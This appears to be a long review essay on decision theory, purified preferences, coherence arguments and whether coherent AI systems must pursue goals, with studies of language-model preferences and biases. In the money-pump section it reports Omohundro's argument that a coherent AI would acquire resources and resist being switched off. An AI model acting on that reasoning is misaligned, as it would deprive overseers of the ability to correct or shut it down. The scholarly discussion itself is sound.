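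One candidate for the inner agent is System 2, the psychologists' term for slow, reflective thinking, as opposed to the fast, automatic System 1. But System 1 evolved first, and System 2 seems mainly to help when System 1 runs into difficulty, so Infante and colleagues see no reason to expect System 2 to have a complete set of preferences of its own.

### SuperReasoner in the cafeteria

Their main argument is a thought experiment based on an example from Thaler and Sunstein. Joe goes to a cafeteria that sells cake and fruit, and he takes whichever is at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner is exactly like Joe, except he has Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control, a vast memory and all published information. Would he also take whichever is at the front?

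SuperReasoner knows exactly how much the fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. These facts may not determine how much enjoyment a given improvement in health is worth to him. If they don't, he has no reason to rank either option above the other, and he is drawn, as Joe is, to the one in front. Infante and colleagues argue that he breaks no principle of sound reasoning by choosing it, so his choices can depend on the layout of the counter just as Joe's do.

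If we insisted that a rational person must have a preference between any two options, SuperReasoner would have to invent one, and Joe wouldn't have had that preference all along. Defenders of the inner agent would need to show that good reasoning always produces a ranking, and Infante and colleagues know of no argument that it does.

Hausman (2016), in *On the Econ within*, questions three claims he identifies in Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden's critique: that purified preferences have no psychological basis, that there is little evidence about what they are, and that policy should make it easier for people to choose instead of satisfying such preferences. Unlike the economists they criticise, Hausman doesn't think that satisfying someone's preferences is what makes their life go well. He treats preferences as useful evidence of what would benefit a person, and argues that an analyst can discount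 bad evidence without supposing that a perfect set of preferences lies behind it.

In their reply, *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden accept that Hausman doesn't fully endorse the economists' approach, but maintain that he still implicitly relies on an inner rational agent. Beck, in *The Econ within or the Econ above* (2023), suggests defining purified preferences by how well they fit together (structural rationality) rather than by how a flawless reasoner would arrive at them (procedural rationality). This avoids the implausible psychology, but several sets of preferences may fit together equally well, and we would still need a reason to attribute one of them to the person.

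### Three ways to mend a cycle

Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Reversing any one of these preferences makes the set coherent.

- If we reverse the preference for C over A, the order is A, B, C.
- If we reverse the preference for A over B, the order is B, C, A.
- If we reverse the preference for B over C, the order is C, A, B.

Each repair changes just one preference, and each puts a different option first. The axioms of expected utility theory rule out the cycle but allow all three of the resulting orders. If there is one preference the person is clearly least sure of, we might reverse it and keep the other two. But someone whose cycle comes from comparing cars on speed, safety and looks in turn has to decide how much each of these matters, and may never have done so.

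Framing reversals raise the same difficulty. Expected utility theory allows either programme in the disease problem, so it doesn't settle which wording brought out the real preference. Infante and colleagues discuss a 1990 experiment by Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Thaler that measured the gap between two frames in dollars. Some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. Others were given the mug and then said at which prices they would sell it back. Both groups could leave with either the mug or the money, but the median valuation was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers.

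Psychologists explain the gap by saying that losses attract more attention than gains of the same size. That explanation doesn't show whether the sellers overvalued the mug or the choosers undervalued it, so we can't know from the experiment whether an error-free version of one of these students should sell the mug for $5.

Economists can also accept that some comparisons have no answer. Bernheim and Rangel, in *Beyond revealed preference* (2009), rank x above y only if, roughly, the person never chooses y when x is available. For a typical student, this rule ranks the mug above $2 and below $8, but doesn't rank it against $5. Bernheim favours this approach in *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (2009) because a criterion based directly on choices needs no unverifiable assumptions about the objectives behind them.

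Under weak assumptions, this ranking can't contain a cycle. If A ranked above B, B above C and C above A, the person could never choose any of them when all three were available, but they have to choose something. Suppose the person with cyclic choices picks A from the full set. A still ranks above B, and B above C. The criterion avoids a cycle by leaving A and C unranked, because each is sometimes chosen over the other.

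Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that their criterion doesn't settle every comparison, and suggest refining it, for example by ignoring choices people made when they couldn't attend to the options or process the information properly. This would exclude the choice of a shopper who misread a label, but there is no obvious reason to discard either group's valuations of the mug. Without such refinements, the criterion also counts an option as better when a person mistakenly chooses it every time.

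### A false belief or a taste for certainty

The economist Maurice Allais devised a problem in which many people violate expected utility theory. Savage presented it as a lottery in which one of 100 numbered tickets is drawn at random.

| Ticket drawn | Gamble 1 | Gamble 2 | Gamble 3 | Gamble 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $0 | $500,000 | $0 |
| 2–11 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 | $2,500,000 |
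| 12–100 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 | $0 |

Many people prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, because Gamble 1 makes them rich for certain, but prefer Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. In each pair, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under both gambles. On the other eleven tickets, Gamble 1 is identical to Gamble 3, and Gamble 2 is identical to Gamble 4. So anyone who satisfies the independence axiom and prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 must also prefer Gamble 3 to Gamble 4.

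Tversky and Kahneman's prospect theory, which describes how people actually make risky choices, explains the common pattern by "probability weighting". People act as if the difference between a 99% chance and certainty were larger than the difference between 10% and 11%. The doctor in Bleichrodt and colleagues' example would treat this weighting as an error and use the true probabilities instead.

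Infante and colleagues ask where the error is. The experimenters have told participants all the probabilities, and a participant who is asked for the chance of drawing ticket 1 will say 1%. Participants behave as if they had false beliefs, but they may have true beliefs and care about being certain to win.

Suppose someone will pay at most $10 for a ticket with a 1% chance of winning $500. They may value money in proportion to its amount but treat the 1% chance as if it were 2%, in which case the ticket is worth only $5 to them. Or they may understand the odds and enjoy long shots, in which case it is worth $10 and there is nothing to correct. Both explanations fit what the buyer will pay. Asking the buyer what the odds are would reveal a false belief, but a buyer who answers correctly might still treat 1% as 2% when deciding what to pay. To call that an error, we need an independent argument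 that people should value gambles by their expected utility.

### Preferences that come from the first answer

In all these cases the person at least had some preferences to correct. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), argue that people often have no definite idea of what a thing is worth to them until someone asks. They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard, with an average shop price of about $70. For each product, the students said whether they would buy it at a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then stated the most they would pay. They knew that their answers might commit them to buying one of the products.

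Students whose digits were in the highest fifth would pay $55.64 on average for the keyboard, compared with $16.09 for those in the lowest fifth. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard more than a cordless trackball. They seemed to know which they preferred but not how much either was worth to them.

Students might have taken the number as a hint about the price of an unfamiliar product, so the second experiment used an unpleasant high-pitched noise that participants could try first. After 132 people had listened to it for 30 seconds, the experimenters asked some whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, asked others about 50 cents, and gave the rest no figure. Everyone then stated the lowest payment they would accept for hearing the noise for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. The average was 40 cents in the 10-cent group, 60 cents in the 50-cent group and 44 cents in the group with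 no figure. All three groups asked for more money for longer noises, in similar proportions, and the gap between them did not close over nine rounds.

Ariely and colleagues suggest that people begin with a range of acceptable prices, let something irrelevant determine their first answer, and then stay consistent with it. Someone who has agreed to pay $25 for an average bottle of wine will pay more than $25 for a better one. If they remember all their earlier choices and accept transitivity, their choices will never form a cycle. So a person could be perfectly coherent and still have prices that depend on a number they happened to hear first, and correcting inconsistencies would not reveal any earlier, truer prices.

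These people's preferences were not entirely arbitrary. In a third experiment, participants with high social security numbers demanded $5.76 on average to listen to the noise, and those with low numbers demanded $3.55. But when they ranked the noise against other annoyances, such as missing a bus or having a blood test, their social security numbers made no detectable difference. They disliked the noise fairly consistently but had no stable sense of how much money would make up for it.

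The size of the effect is in doubt. In *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) repeated the second experiment with 116 students in Bologna. The average price was 19.6 euro cents in the 10-cent group and 25.2 in the 50-cent group, a difference of 29%, compared with 50% in the original. If the anchor had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about a quarter of the time. The difference also disappeared when they stopped capping answers above 100 cents. They stress that theirs is one small experiment, and they couldn't compare the results in detail because the original data are lost.

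Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson replied in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review* (2013) that the replication was too imprecise to distinguish no effect from a large one. Nearly half the prices were 10 cents or less, so a low anchor had little room to pull them down. A later meta-analysis of 53 studies of anchored prices, by Maniadis and two co-authors, found a moderate effect, smaller than in the early studies. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* reports a large average effect of about 0.8 standard deviations across judgements of all kinds. An irrelevant number can therefore probably shift what people will pay, but a threefold difference like the one for the keyboard is unlikely to be typical.

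### Inferring goals from behaviour

Observing more of what people do would not by itself solve the problem, as Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They were interested in programs that try to learn what people want by watching them, but the result applies to any observer.

They divide an agent into two parts. A reward function R gives a number to each action in each situation, and represents the agent's goals. A planner p turns a reward function into behaviour, and represents how well the agent pursues its goals, including all its biases. The observer sees only the behaviour, p(R), and has to work out both p and R from it. This is like finding two numbers from their sum. For any reward function, there is some planner that would turn it into the observed behaviour.

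Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation does not reliably rule out absurd ones, because three absurd explanations are always about as simple as any explanation can be. Let R be a reward of 1 for doing exactly what the person would do in each situation, and 0 for anything else.

- The person is perfectly rational and has reward R, so whatever they do is what they most want.
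- The person is perfectly anti-rational and has reward −R. They always choose what they want least.
- The person is indifferent. Their reward is zero for everything, and the planner produces the same behaviour whatever the reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Any correct explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and the absurd explanations add only a few lines of code to that, such as "maximise" or "minimise". So no correct explanation can be shorter than these by more than a small fixed amount. A sensible explanation will usually be longer, because it must also specify which parts of the behaviour come from goals and which from errors.

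Watching the person for longer doesn't help either, since all three explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation. If Joe eats the cake and then says he regrets it, the first explanation is that he wanted to eat the cake and also wanted to say he regretted it. To count his regret as evidence that eating it was a mistake, we have to assume that people's stated regrets usually reflect their goals. We could also choose between the explanations by assuming that people are fairly competent at simple, familiar tasks, that they mostly want similar things, or that a particular influence, such as an irrelevant anchor, always causes errors.

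People constantly make such assumptions about each other, often successfully, and the theorem is no reason to stop. But the assumptions are partly about what ought to count as an error, so we can't infer them from observed behaviour alone. Studying the brain could rule out some planners by showing how a person reached a choice, but we would still need to decide which parts of that process represent what the person wants.

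### What a fully informed self would want

Some philosophers define a person's good by what an improved version of that person would want. In Peter Railton's 1986 account, the improved version is fully and vividly informed, makes no errors of reasoning, and considers what it would want its actual self to pursue. This last condition matters because the two selves have different needs. Someone who knows every street in a city has no use for a map, but would want their lost former self to have one.

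David Sobel objected in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that a single person may be unable to have all the required information. To compare different lives fairly, the improved self must know what each is like from the inside. One of Sobel's examples is an Amish person who knows little of the alternatives. Someone who vividly knows many other ways of living can't experience that life as the Amish person does.

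The improved self might instead sample the lives one after another, but its experience of each would then depend on the lives before it. If it forgot each life before starting the next and recovered the memories at the end, we would have to trust the verdict of someone who had just remembered them all at once. Sobel also worried that the improved self might see its former condition as we would see severe brain damage, and conclude that the actual person would be better off dead.

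Connie Rosati argued in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) that gaining information can change a person as well as add to what they know. How someone responds to an experience depends on their temperament and abilities, and the experience can change both. A shy person who had vividly lived through a career on the stage might no longer be shy. Someone who had become able to appreciate every life open to them might have little in common with the original self they were supposed to advise. Rosati asks why the original person should accept advice from someone who knows more but may also care about different things.

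These objections are strongest against the requirement of full information. A person can correct a particular slip, such as a mistaken sum, without experiencing other lives or becoming someone else.

### Errors that people disown

People can often recognise such slips themselves, as they did when they saw the paired gambles combined. Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. For example, energy suppliers may sell the same product at different prices, and a customer who picks a more expensive tariff because the price lists are confusing presumably wanted to pay less. If a person would reject a choice once they understood the problem, we can correct it by their own standards, without appealing to a hidden agent.

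Savage did this with his own choices. When he first saw Allais's problem, he preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. After setting out the tickets, he asked himself whether he would give up a guaranteed $500,000 for a ten-in-eleven chance of $2,500,000. He decided he would not, changed his mind about Gambles 3 and 4, and said he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues reply that he had only added a third choice and trusted it more than the other two. Someone else might reflect just as carefully and settle the conflict the other way.

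Experiments on whether people correct choices that violate axioms of rationality give mixed results. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974) that people went on violating the independence axiom even after reading arguments for it. In *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck first asked participants which axioms they wanted their choices to satisfy, then showed them where their choices conflicted with those axioms. Many revised the choices. This is good evidence that they regarded those choices as mistakes, though people can usually revise a choice in more than one way to satisfy an axiom.

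A doctor treating an unconscious patient can't wait for the patient to reflect, and may have to fill gaps in the patient's preferences to reach a decision. Infante and colleagues have no objection if the doctor treats this as "regularising" the data. They compare the doctor to an economist whose model gives every worker one home address. If a worker has two homes, the economist has to pick one, but doesn't claim to have discovered where the worker really lives.

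## Would a coherent mind pursue goals?

Suppose someone's preferences became coherent, whether through reflection or because a doctor or an economist filled in the gaps. We might expect this person to always be working towards some goal. A mind is goal-directed if it chooses actions because they contribute to some outcome, and keeps doing so as circumstances change. Several writers on artificial intelligence have argued that coherence leads to goal-directedness. Their argument begins with a trader who exploits someone's circular preferences.

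### The money pump

An agent owns A. It prefers C to A, B to C, and A to B, and would pay 1 for each swap. A trader offers it these three swaps in turn.

| Swap | Agent now holds | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| A for C | C | 1 |
| C for B | B | 2 |
| B for A | A | 3 |

The agent has the same A as before and is 3 poorer, and the trader can begin again. Philosophers call this a money pump.

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2019), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, treats the money pump as one of a large family of results indicating that an agent must have consistent preferences if it doesn't defeat its own purposes. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had made a similar argument in 2007, claiming to derive the expected-utility theorem from an agent's lack of vulnerabilities instead of from axioms. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he added that such an agent would tend to protect itself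 and acquire resources, because doing so helps with almost any aim.

The argument starts from the claim that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility can lose things it values and get nothing in return. A sufficiently intelligent agent would notice and correct this, so it would maximise expected utility. Such an agent has aims, and it will gather resources and resist being switched off in order to achieve them. Critics have challenged almost every step.

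### An agent that sees the trader coming

The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* warns that the simple money pump has a serious flaw. An agent that knows which swaps are coming can work backwards from the last one. Suppose trading ends as soon as the agent refuses a swap. If it held B, it would pay to get A. Swapping C for B would therefore leave it with A, having paid 2 more. It prefers C to A, so once it has C, it keeps it. At the start, then, it pays 1 to swap A for something it prefers, and nobody has exploited it.

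A trader can also exploit an agent that looks ahead, using a different sequence of offers. Suppose the same agent starts with nothing. The trader first offers it A for 1. If it declines, he offers it B for free, and if it declines that too, he lets it choose between A and C for free. At the last choice the agent would pick C. It prefers B to C, so it would take B at the second offer. Its first choice is then between paying 1 for A and getting B for free, and it pays for A, even though it could have had A for free by declining the first two offers and choosing A at the end.

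The agent could still escape by deciding at the start to wait for the free A, and sticking to this plan even when it would rather have B or C. It would then keep both its money and its circular preferences. In *Money Pumps, Synchronic and Diachronic*, Yair Levy (2014) argues that a newer version of the pump, meant to prevent such escapes, still allows similar ones. So if circular preferences are irrational, the threat of losing money doesn't fully explain why.

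### Preferences with gaps

Even a perfect money pump against cyclic preferences would not show that an intelligent agent must maximise expected utility, because that requires preferences that satisfy all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, including completeness. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley examined the theorems that writers on AI usually cite and found none that proves the claim. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's describe agents that satisfy certain axioms, but they are not about exploitation. Dutch book arguments concern credences and place no limits on preferences. The complete class theorem does concern losing strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

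Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) offers a money pump for each of the axioms. Thornley replies that these are arguments with debatable assumptions, not theorems. Gustafsson also presents the axioms as requirements of rationality, and someone could accept that without predicting that advanced machines will satisfy them. His pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume that the agent's preferences are complete, so it matters a great deal whether an agent with incomplete preferences can be exploited.

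Thornley's example of a gap in someone's preferences is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. We can tell a gap from indifference by making one option slightly better. Someone indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer whichever pot gains a dollar. But adding a dollar to the egg may not settle the choice between it and the album. Let A be the egg, A+ the egg with the dollar, and B the album. An agent with this gap prefers A+ to A but has no preference between B and either of them.

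Ruth Chang suggested in 1997 how such an agent could lose out. It starts with A+. It has no preference between A+ and B, so it may swap A+ for B. It also has no preference between B and A, so it may then swap B for A. It ends up with A, the egg without the dollar, which it likes less than A+.

However, the agent doesn't have to make both swaps. Thornley proposes that it never choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. Once it has swapped A+ for B, it refuses to swap B for A. This doesn't go against its preferences, because it doesn't prefer A to B, and the gap between them remains.

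Thornley also argues that the policy never requires the agent to act against a preference. He assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which offers are coming, and that it can predict its own choices. Suppose the agent has turned down X and now has to choose between Y and Z. The policy could force it to act against a preference only by ruling out Y because Y is worse than X, and leaving Z, which is worse than Y. But then, by transitivity, Z is also worse than X. Since both remaining options would be worse than X, an agent that had looked ahead would have taken X.

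The agent refuses to swap B for A only because it used to have A+. If someone offered it a choice between A and B on another day, it might take either. This counts against the objection that the agent simply prefers B to A. The objection has more force within a single series of trades, where the agent behaves much as if it had picked a complete ranking at random at the start and stuck to it. An observer could easily mistake its preferences for complete ones. The policy also requires memory and foresight, which limited agents have to ration.

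Adam Bales reached a similar conclusion in *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2023). He finds that we can't infer that an AI will maximise expected utility from the premise that it will avoid exploitation, though he thinks the way this argument fails can teach us something about how to model advanced AI.

### The twitching robot

An agent that satisfies every axiom might still not pursue anything we would recognise as a goal. In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, Rohin Shah (2018) pointed out that any behaviour maximises some utility function, as long as utility can depend on the whole history. Armstrong and Mindermann used the same trick for their perfectly rational person, who gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever they would do anyway. With a reward like this, a robot that only twitches scores 1 at every step, and because no other behaviour could score more, it maximises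 utility perfectly by this measure.

Counting whole histories also weakens the money pump argument. Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and later pays to fly home. They have paid twice to end up where they started, but the airline hasn't exploited them, because they wanted to spend time in Paris. Similarly, an agent that pays 3 to go from A to C to B and back to A may have wanted the round trip. We can call the 3 a loss only if we assume the agent cares about what it has at the end.

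Shah concludes only that we cannot infer from an agent's intelligence alone that it is goal-directed. People might still build goal-directed machines because they find them useful, which he treats as a separate question.

### Pressure towards coherence

Grace accepts that a coherent agent could, in principle, do nothing but twitch, but she argues that coherence can make some kinds of behaviour more likely without ruling any out. She also argues that an agent is coherent only if its behaviour fits the preferences it actually has, and that it isn't enough for an observer to invent a utility function that fits the behaviour.

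She compares two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is happy to stay there. The other is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. The cars look the same from outside, but the second couple will probably drive off once they resolve their conflict. In the same way, a twitching robot whose preferences conflict has a reason to change, even if its twitching looks optimal under some utility function.

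Another of Grace's examples is a software assistant that arranges a gym membership. It signs its user up for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for less than they had for $5. If the assistant prefers its user to have more money and a better membership, it has a reason to stop doing this. Its makers have a reason to fix it, and rival assistants that don't waste money have an advantage over it. Grace expects coherence to spread in these ways.

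Grace also thinks that becoming more coherent usually makes an agent more goal-directed. Imagine an agent that values a red ball at anywhere from 10 to 15 blue ones, depending on the occasion. A trader could sell it a red ball for 15 blue balls and buy it back for 10. If the agent becomes more coherent, it will more likely settle on a fixed value, such as 12, than start to value one particular sequence of trades for its own sake. It will then want roughly what it wanted before and waste less effort. Grace compares the incoherent agent to a company that rotates between three chief executives, each of whom undoes some of the last one's work.

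This is a good reason to expect that an agent that already cares about outcomes will pursue them more effectively as it becomes more coherent, but a weaker reason to expect agents to care about outcomes in the first place. If an agent cared only about following a rule, such as never interrupting anyone, resolving its conflicts would make it follow the rule more reliably. Grace expects AI systems to start out caring about ordinary things like money, points or clicks. If so, the goal comes from the system's design or training, and coherence only makes the system better at pursuing it. Training can easily supply such goals, since a program that developers grade on its results scores badly when it runs in circles. But that argument is about how people train programs, and Shah's point about coherence still holds.

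Grace doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure toward coherence is. People still violate the independence axiom in Allais's problem, so hundreds of thousands of years have not made humans coherent. The pressure may not apply to a system that has nothing like preferences. Removing an inconsistency also takes effort, so a limited agent has little reason to remove one that nobody is exploiting.

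### What coherence leaves open

Coherence doesn't determine what an agent wants, as Yudkowsky himself points out. A person who wants to cure a disease and one who wants to spread it can be equally coherent.

The agent also doesn't need far-reaching goals. Someone who cares only about finishing today's crossword can satisfy every axiom without having any plans for tomorrow. Chess programs choose moves to win and play far better than any human, but their goal concerns only the position on the board, and standard ones don't try to get a faster computer.

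Coherence also does not supply the motivation to act. Someone could consistently rank every way of spending the day and still stay in bed. If a preference is a judgement about which option is better, their ranking may be perfectly coherent without moving them to act. If a preference is just a disposition to choose, they prefer staying in bed, and that satisfies the axioms too. Under either definition, the axioms do not require them to get up or to look for options that nobody has offered them.

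### Consistent answers from language models

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, can be used to test whether systems that rank outcomes consistently also pursue goals. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues asked 18 open and 5 proprietary models to compare pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The models had to answer "A" or "B", and the researchers asked each question with the outcomes in both orders and combined the answers.

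They then looked for utilities that would explain the answers. In their model, the utility of an outcome varies from one occasion to the next along a bell curve with average μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If x has an average utility of 1 and y of 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the language model should choose x with probability Φ(1), or about 84% of the time. The better such utilities predict a model's answers, the more coherent its preferences.

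The fit improved as models became larger. Among the largest, preferences formed a cycle in fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes. Deciding each comparison by coin toss would have produced cycles in 25% of triples, because two of the eight possible patterns of preference among three outcomes are cycles. The larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at its expected utility.

Mazeika and colleagues tested goal pursuit with open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire in a particular museum. They measured how often the model named the painting to which it had given the highest utility. This share also rose with model size, to more than 60% for the largest models, so coherence and the tendency to choose the preferred outcome rose together in these tests. But the models only had to name a painting, with no obstacles to overcome and no plan to carry out.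 The test therefore provides little evidence about whether a model would keep working towards an outcome as circumstances changed.

The method may also make the models look more coherent than they are. A model that always answers "A", whatever the options, contradicts itself every time the researchers swap the order. But its answers average to one half across the two orders, so it looks indifferent. The models also couldn't answer "neither" or "equal", so the researchers had to infer indifference from mixed answers.

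It is also unclear whose preferences the utilities represent. Larger models gave more similar rankings, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute to overlapping training data. A model trained on enough human writing could rank outcomes consistently by learning how people usually rate them. The researchers could predict a model's utilities from its internal activity, but this would also be true if the model only represented other people's ratings.

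Some of the rankings were ones nobody would have chosen on purpose. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, answered as if one life in Japan were worth roughly ten in the United States, though it might deny such a preference if asked directly. If these answers reflect values, they illustrate that consistency does little to make values good.

### Human-like biases in models

The same study found that larger models were more like inconsistent humans in one way. The researchers offered models a choice between $1,000 now and another sum in 1 to 60 months, and worked out how quickly money lost value with delay. With exponential discounting, each month of delay reduces the value by the same proportion. With hyperbolic discounting, the value falls proportionally faster in the first few months than later. The hyperbolic curve, which tends to fit people's choices, fitted better the larger the model was.

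Hyperbolic discounters change their minds as time passes. Suppose an agent divides any sum by 1 + 0.1t, where t is the delay in months. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,050 next month, which is worth only 1,050 / 1.1 = $955 to it. If we delay both payments by a year, they are worth 1,000 / 2.2 = $455 and 1,050 / 2.3 = $457, so it prefers to wait for the larger sum. When the year is up, it will want the $1,000 instead. An agent that discounts this way works against its own earlier plans, even if its preferences at any one moment contain no cycle. Mazeika and colleagues emphasise a different feature of the hyperbolic curve, which is that it gives considerable weight to the distant future.

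In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder gave moral dilemmas to people and to models such as GPT-4o. The models showed a stronger omission bias, a preference for doing nothing over acting, than people did. Most of the models, unlike people, also leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could reverse when the question changed from whether to do something to whether to refrain from it. Cheung and colleagues compared models before and after the training that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that this training was the likely source of both biases.

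This is a framing effect, like the one in the disease problem. A model could pass Mazeika and colleagues' test for cycles and still fail this one, because its ranking can be free of cycles under each wording but change from one wording to another. Developers have since replaced the models tested, and newer ones may have different biases.

### Inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by behaving erratically. They asked each model the same question at least 30 times and divided its error into bias and variance, as statisticians do with estimators. Their measure of "error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance:

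error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

The measure is 0 if a model always gives the same wrong answer, and 1 if its answers vary but are right on average.

The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, all released in 2025. The tasks included science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. Across these tasks, models made less consistent errors when they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were at least as inconsistent, though this trend was noisy.

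In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that the models improved more quickly at aiming for the right point than at reaching it reliably. The researchers conclude that advanced AI's failures on hard tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

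The software developer and blogger RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that this technical sense of incoherence is not the ordinary one, and that the researchers switch between the two senses. A numerical example supports the objection. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 8 and a variance of 2, and a larger model has 1 for each. Error-incoherence rises from 20% to 50%, but only because squared bias falls by a larger proportion than variance. The larger model's total error is 2 rather than 10, and its variance is half the small model's, so it is more consistent.

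Bias also differs from pursuing a wrong goal. Someone who always says Sydney is the capital of Australia is consistently wrong but has no hidden aim. Most of the tasks had a known right answer, which the researchers needed to measure bias, so the results are better evidence about reliability than about motives. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the single measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes.

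The finding on reasoning length is also open to question. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the main experiment doesn't settle it, because it compares different questions, and those that take models longer tend to be harder. Difficulty could therefore explain the inconsistency. Hägele and colleagues partly address this by also comparing answers to the same question. Answers with longer reasoning were about as accurate as those with shorter reasoning, but their errors were more inconsistent. Difficulty probably doesn't explain the whole effect, then, but longer reasoning may not be the cause either, since a model's low confidence in its answer could lead to both longer reasoning and more inconsistency.

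Averaging several answers reduces the problem. With o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged, so averaging ten cut it to about a tenth. An agent acting in the world usually can't do this because it can't undo an action and try again, but it could still check its work and correct mistakes along the way. Commenters on RobertM's critique contrast the paper's conclusion with the work of METR, an organisation that measures how long a task models can complete. That length has grown from minutes for models of 2023 to hours for those of 2025 and 2026. The two findings are compatible, because a model can succeed at longer tasks than its predecessors even if its remaining failures are mostly erratic.

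The evidence from language models therefore doesn't show that coherence and goal pursuit always rise together. Both rose with size in Mazeika and colleagues' tests, but neither they nor Hägele and colleagues varied a model's coherence while keeping its other abilities the same. Training could be producing both. Greater ability may also make up for a lack of coherence. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* reports that Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who worked on *The Hot Mess of AI*, suggested in 2023 that the capability an agent brings to a goal is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. If its total capability grew tenfold while that fraction fell from 80% to 40%, it would be five times as effective at pursuing the goal.

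## What would a person lose without biases?

Humans already have goals, so removing their errors might help them get what they want. But some psychologists, economists and philosophers argue that people depend on their biases for motivation, happiness or learning. Others point to patients with brain damage whose lives go badly even though they reason well. To assess these claims, we need to know whether the benefit is real and whether the bias causes it. A bias may also help only because it makes up for another human weakness, and an agent without that weakness wouldn't need it.

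### Elliot and the four decks

The neurologist Antonio Damasio described the best-known of these patients, Elliot, in *Descartes' Error* (1994). Elliot was a successful businessman until a brain tumour and the surgery to remove it damaged his ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area above the eyes that is involved in emotion and in judging what things are worth. He still did well on tests of intelligence and memory, but he could spend an afternoon deciding whether to sort documents by date or by size. He lost his job, went bankrupt in a business venture and divorced twice, and he described all this with little feeling. In the laboratory, he could list ways of handling a social problem and predict their consequences, but he said he still wouldn't know what to do. *Emotion-based learning* describes other patients with similar damage and normal intelligence who repeatedly enter unsuitable relationships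 and business deals.

Damasio proposed that bodily feelings mark options as good or bad on the basis of past experience, which he called the somatic marker hypothesis. Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues designed the Iowa gambling task to test patients like Elliot. Players start with $2,000 and draw 100 cards from four decks. Every card pays something, but some also carry a loss. The payoffs below follow *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?*

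| Deck | Payment per card | Losses in ten cards | Result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | five, from $150 to $350 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | one of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | five of $50 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | one of $250 | +$250 |

Healthy players gradually moved to decks C and D, while the patients kept preferring the bad decks, A and B. Only the healthy players began to sweat slightly before drawing from a bad deck. According to *How Neurobiology Elucidates the Role of Emotions in Financial Decision-Making*, patients kept drawing from the bad decks even though they said these were riskier and paid less.

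Bechara and colleagues reported in 1997 that healthy players began to avoid the bad decks before they could explain why, as if guided by feeling. Tiago Maia and James McClelland objected in 2004 that the study's questions had been too vague to reveal what players knew. According to *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data*, they asked players to rate each deck, give reasons, and estimate its average result. Players who were choosing well could nearly always say enough to justify their choices. Defenders of the somatic marker hypothesis reply, according to *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making*, that other kinds of evidence support it and that somatic markers need not be unconscious or replace reasoning.

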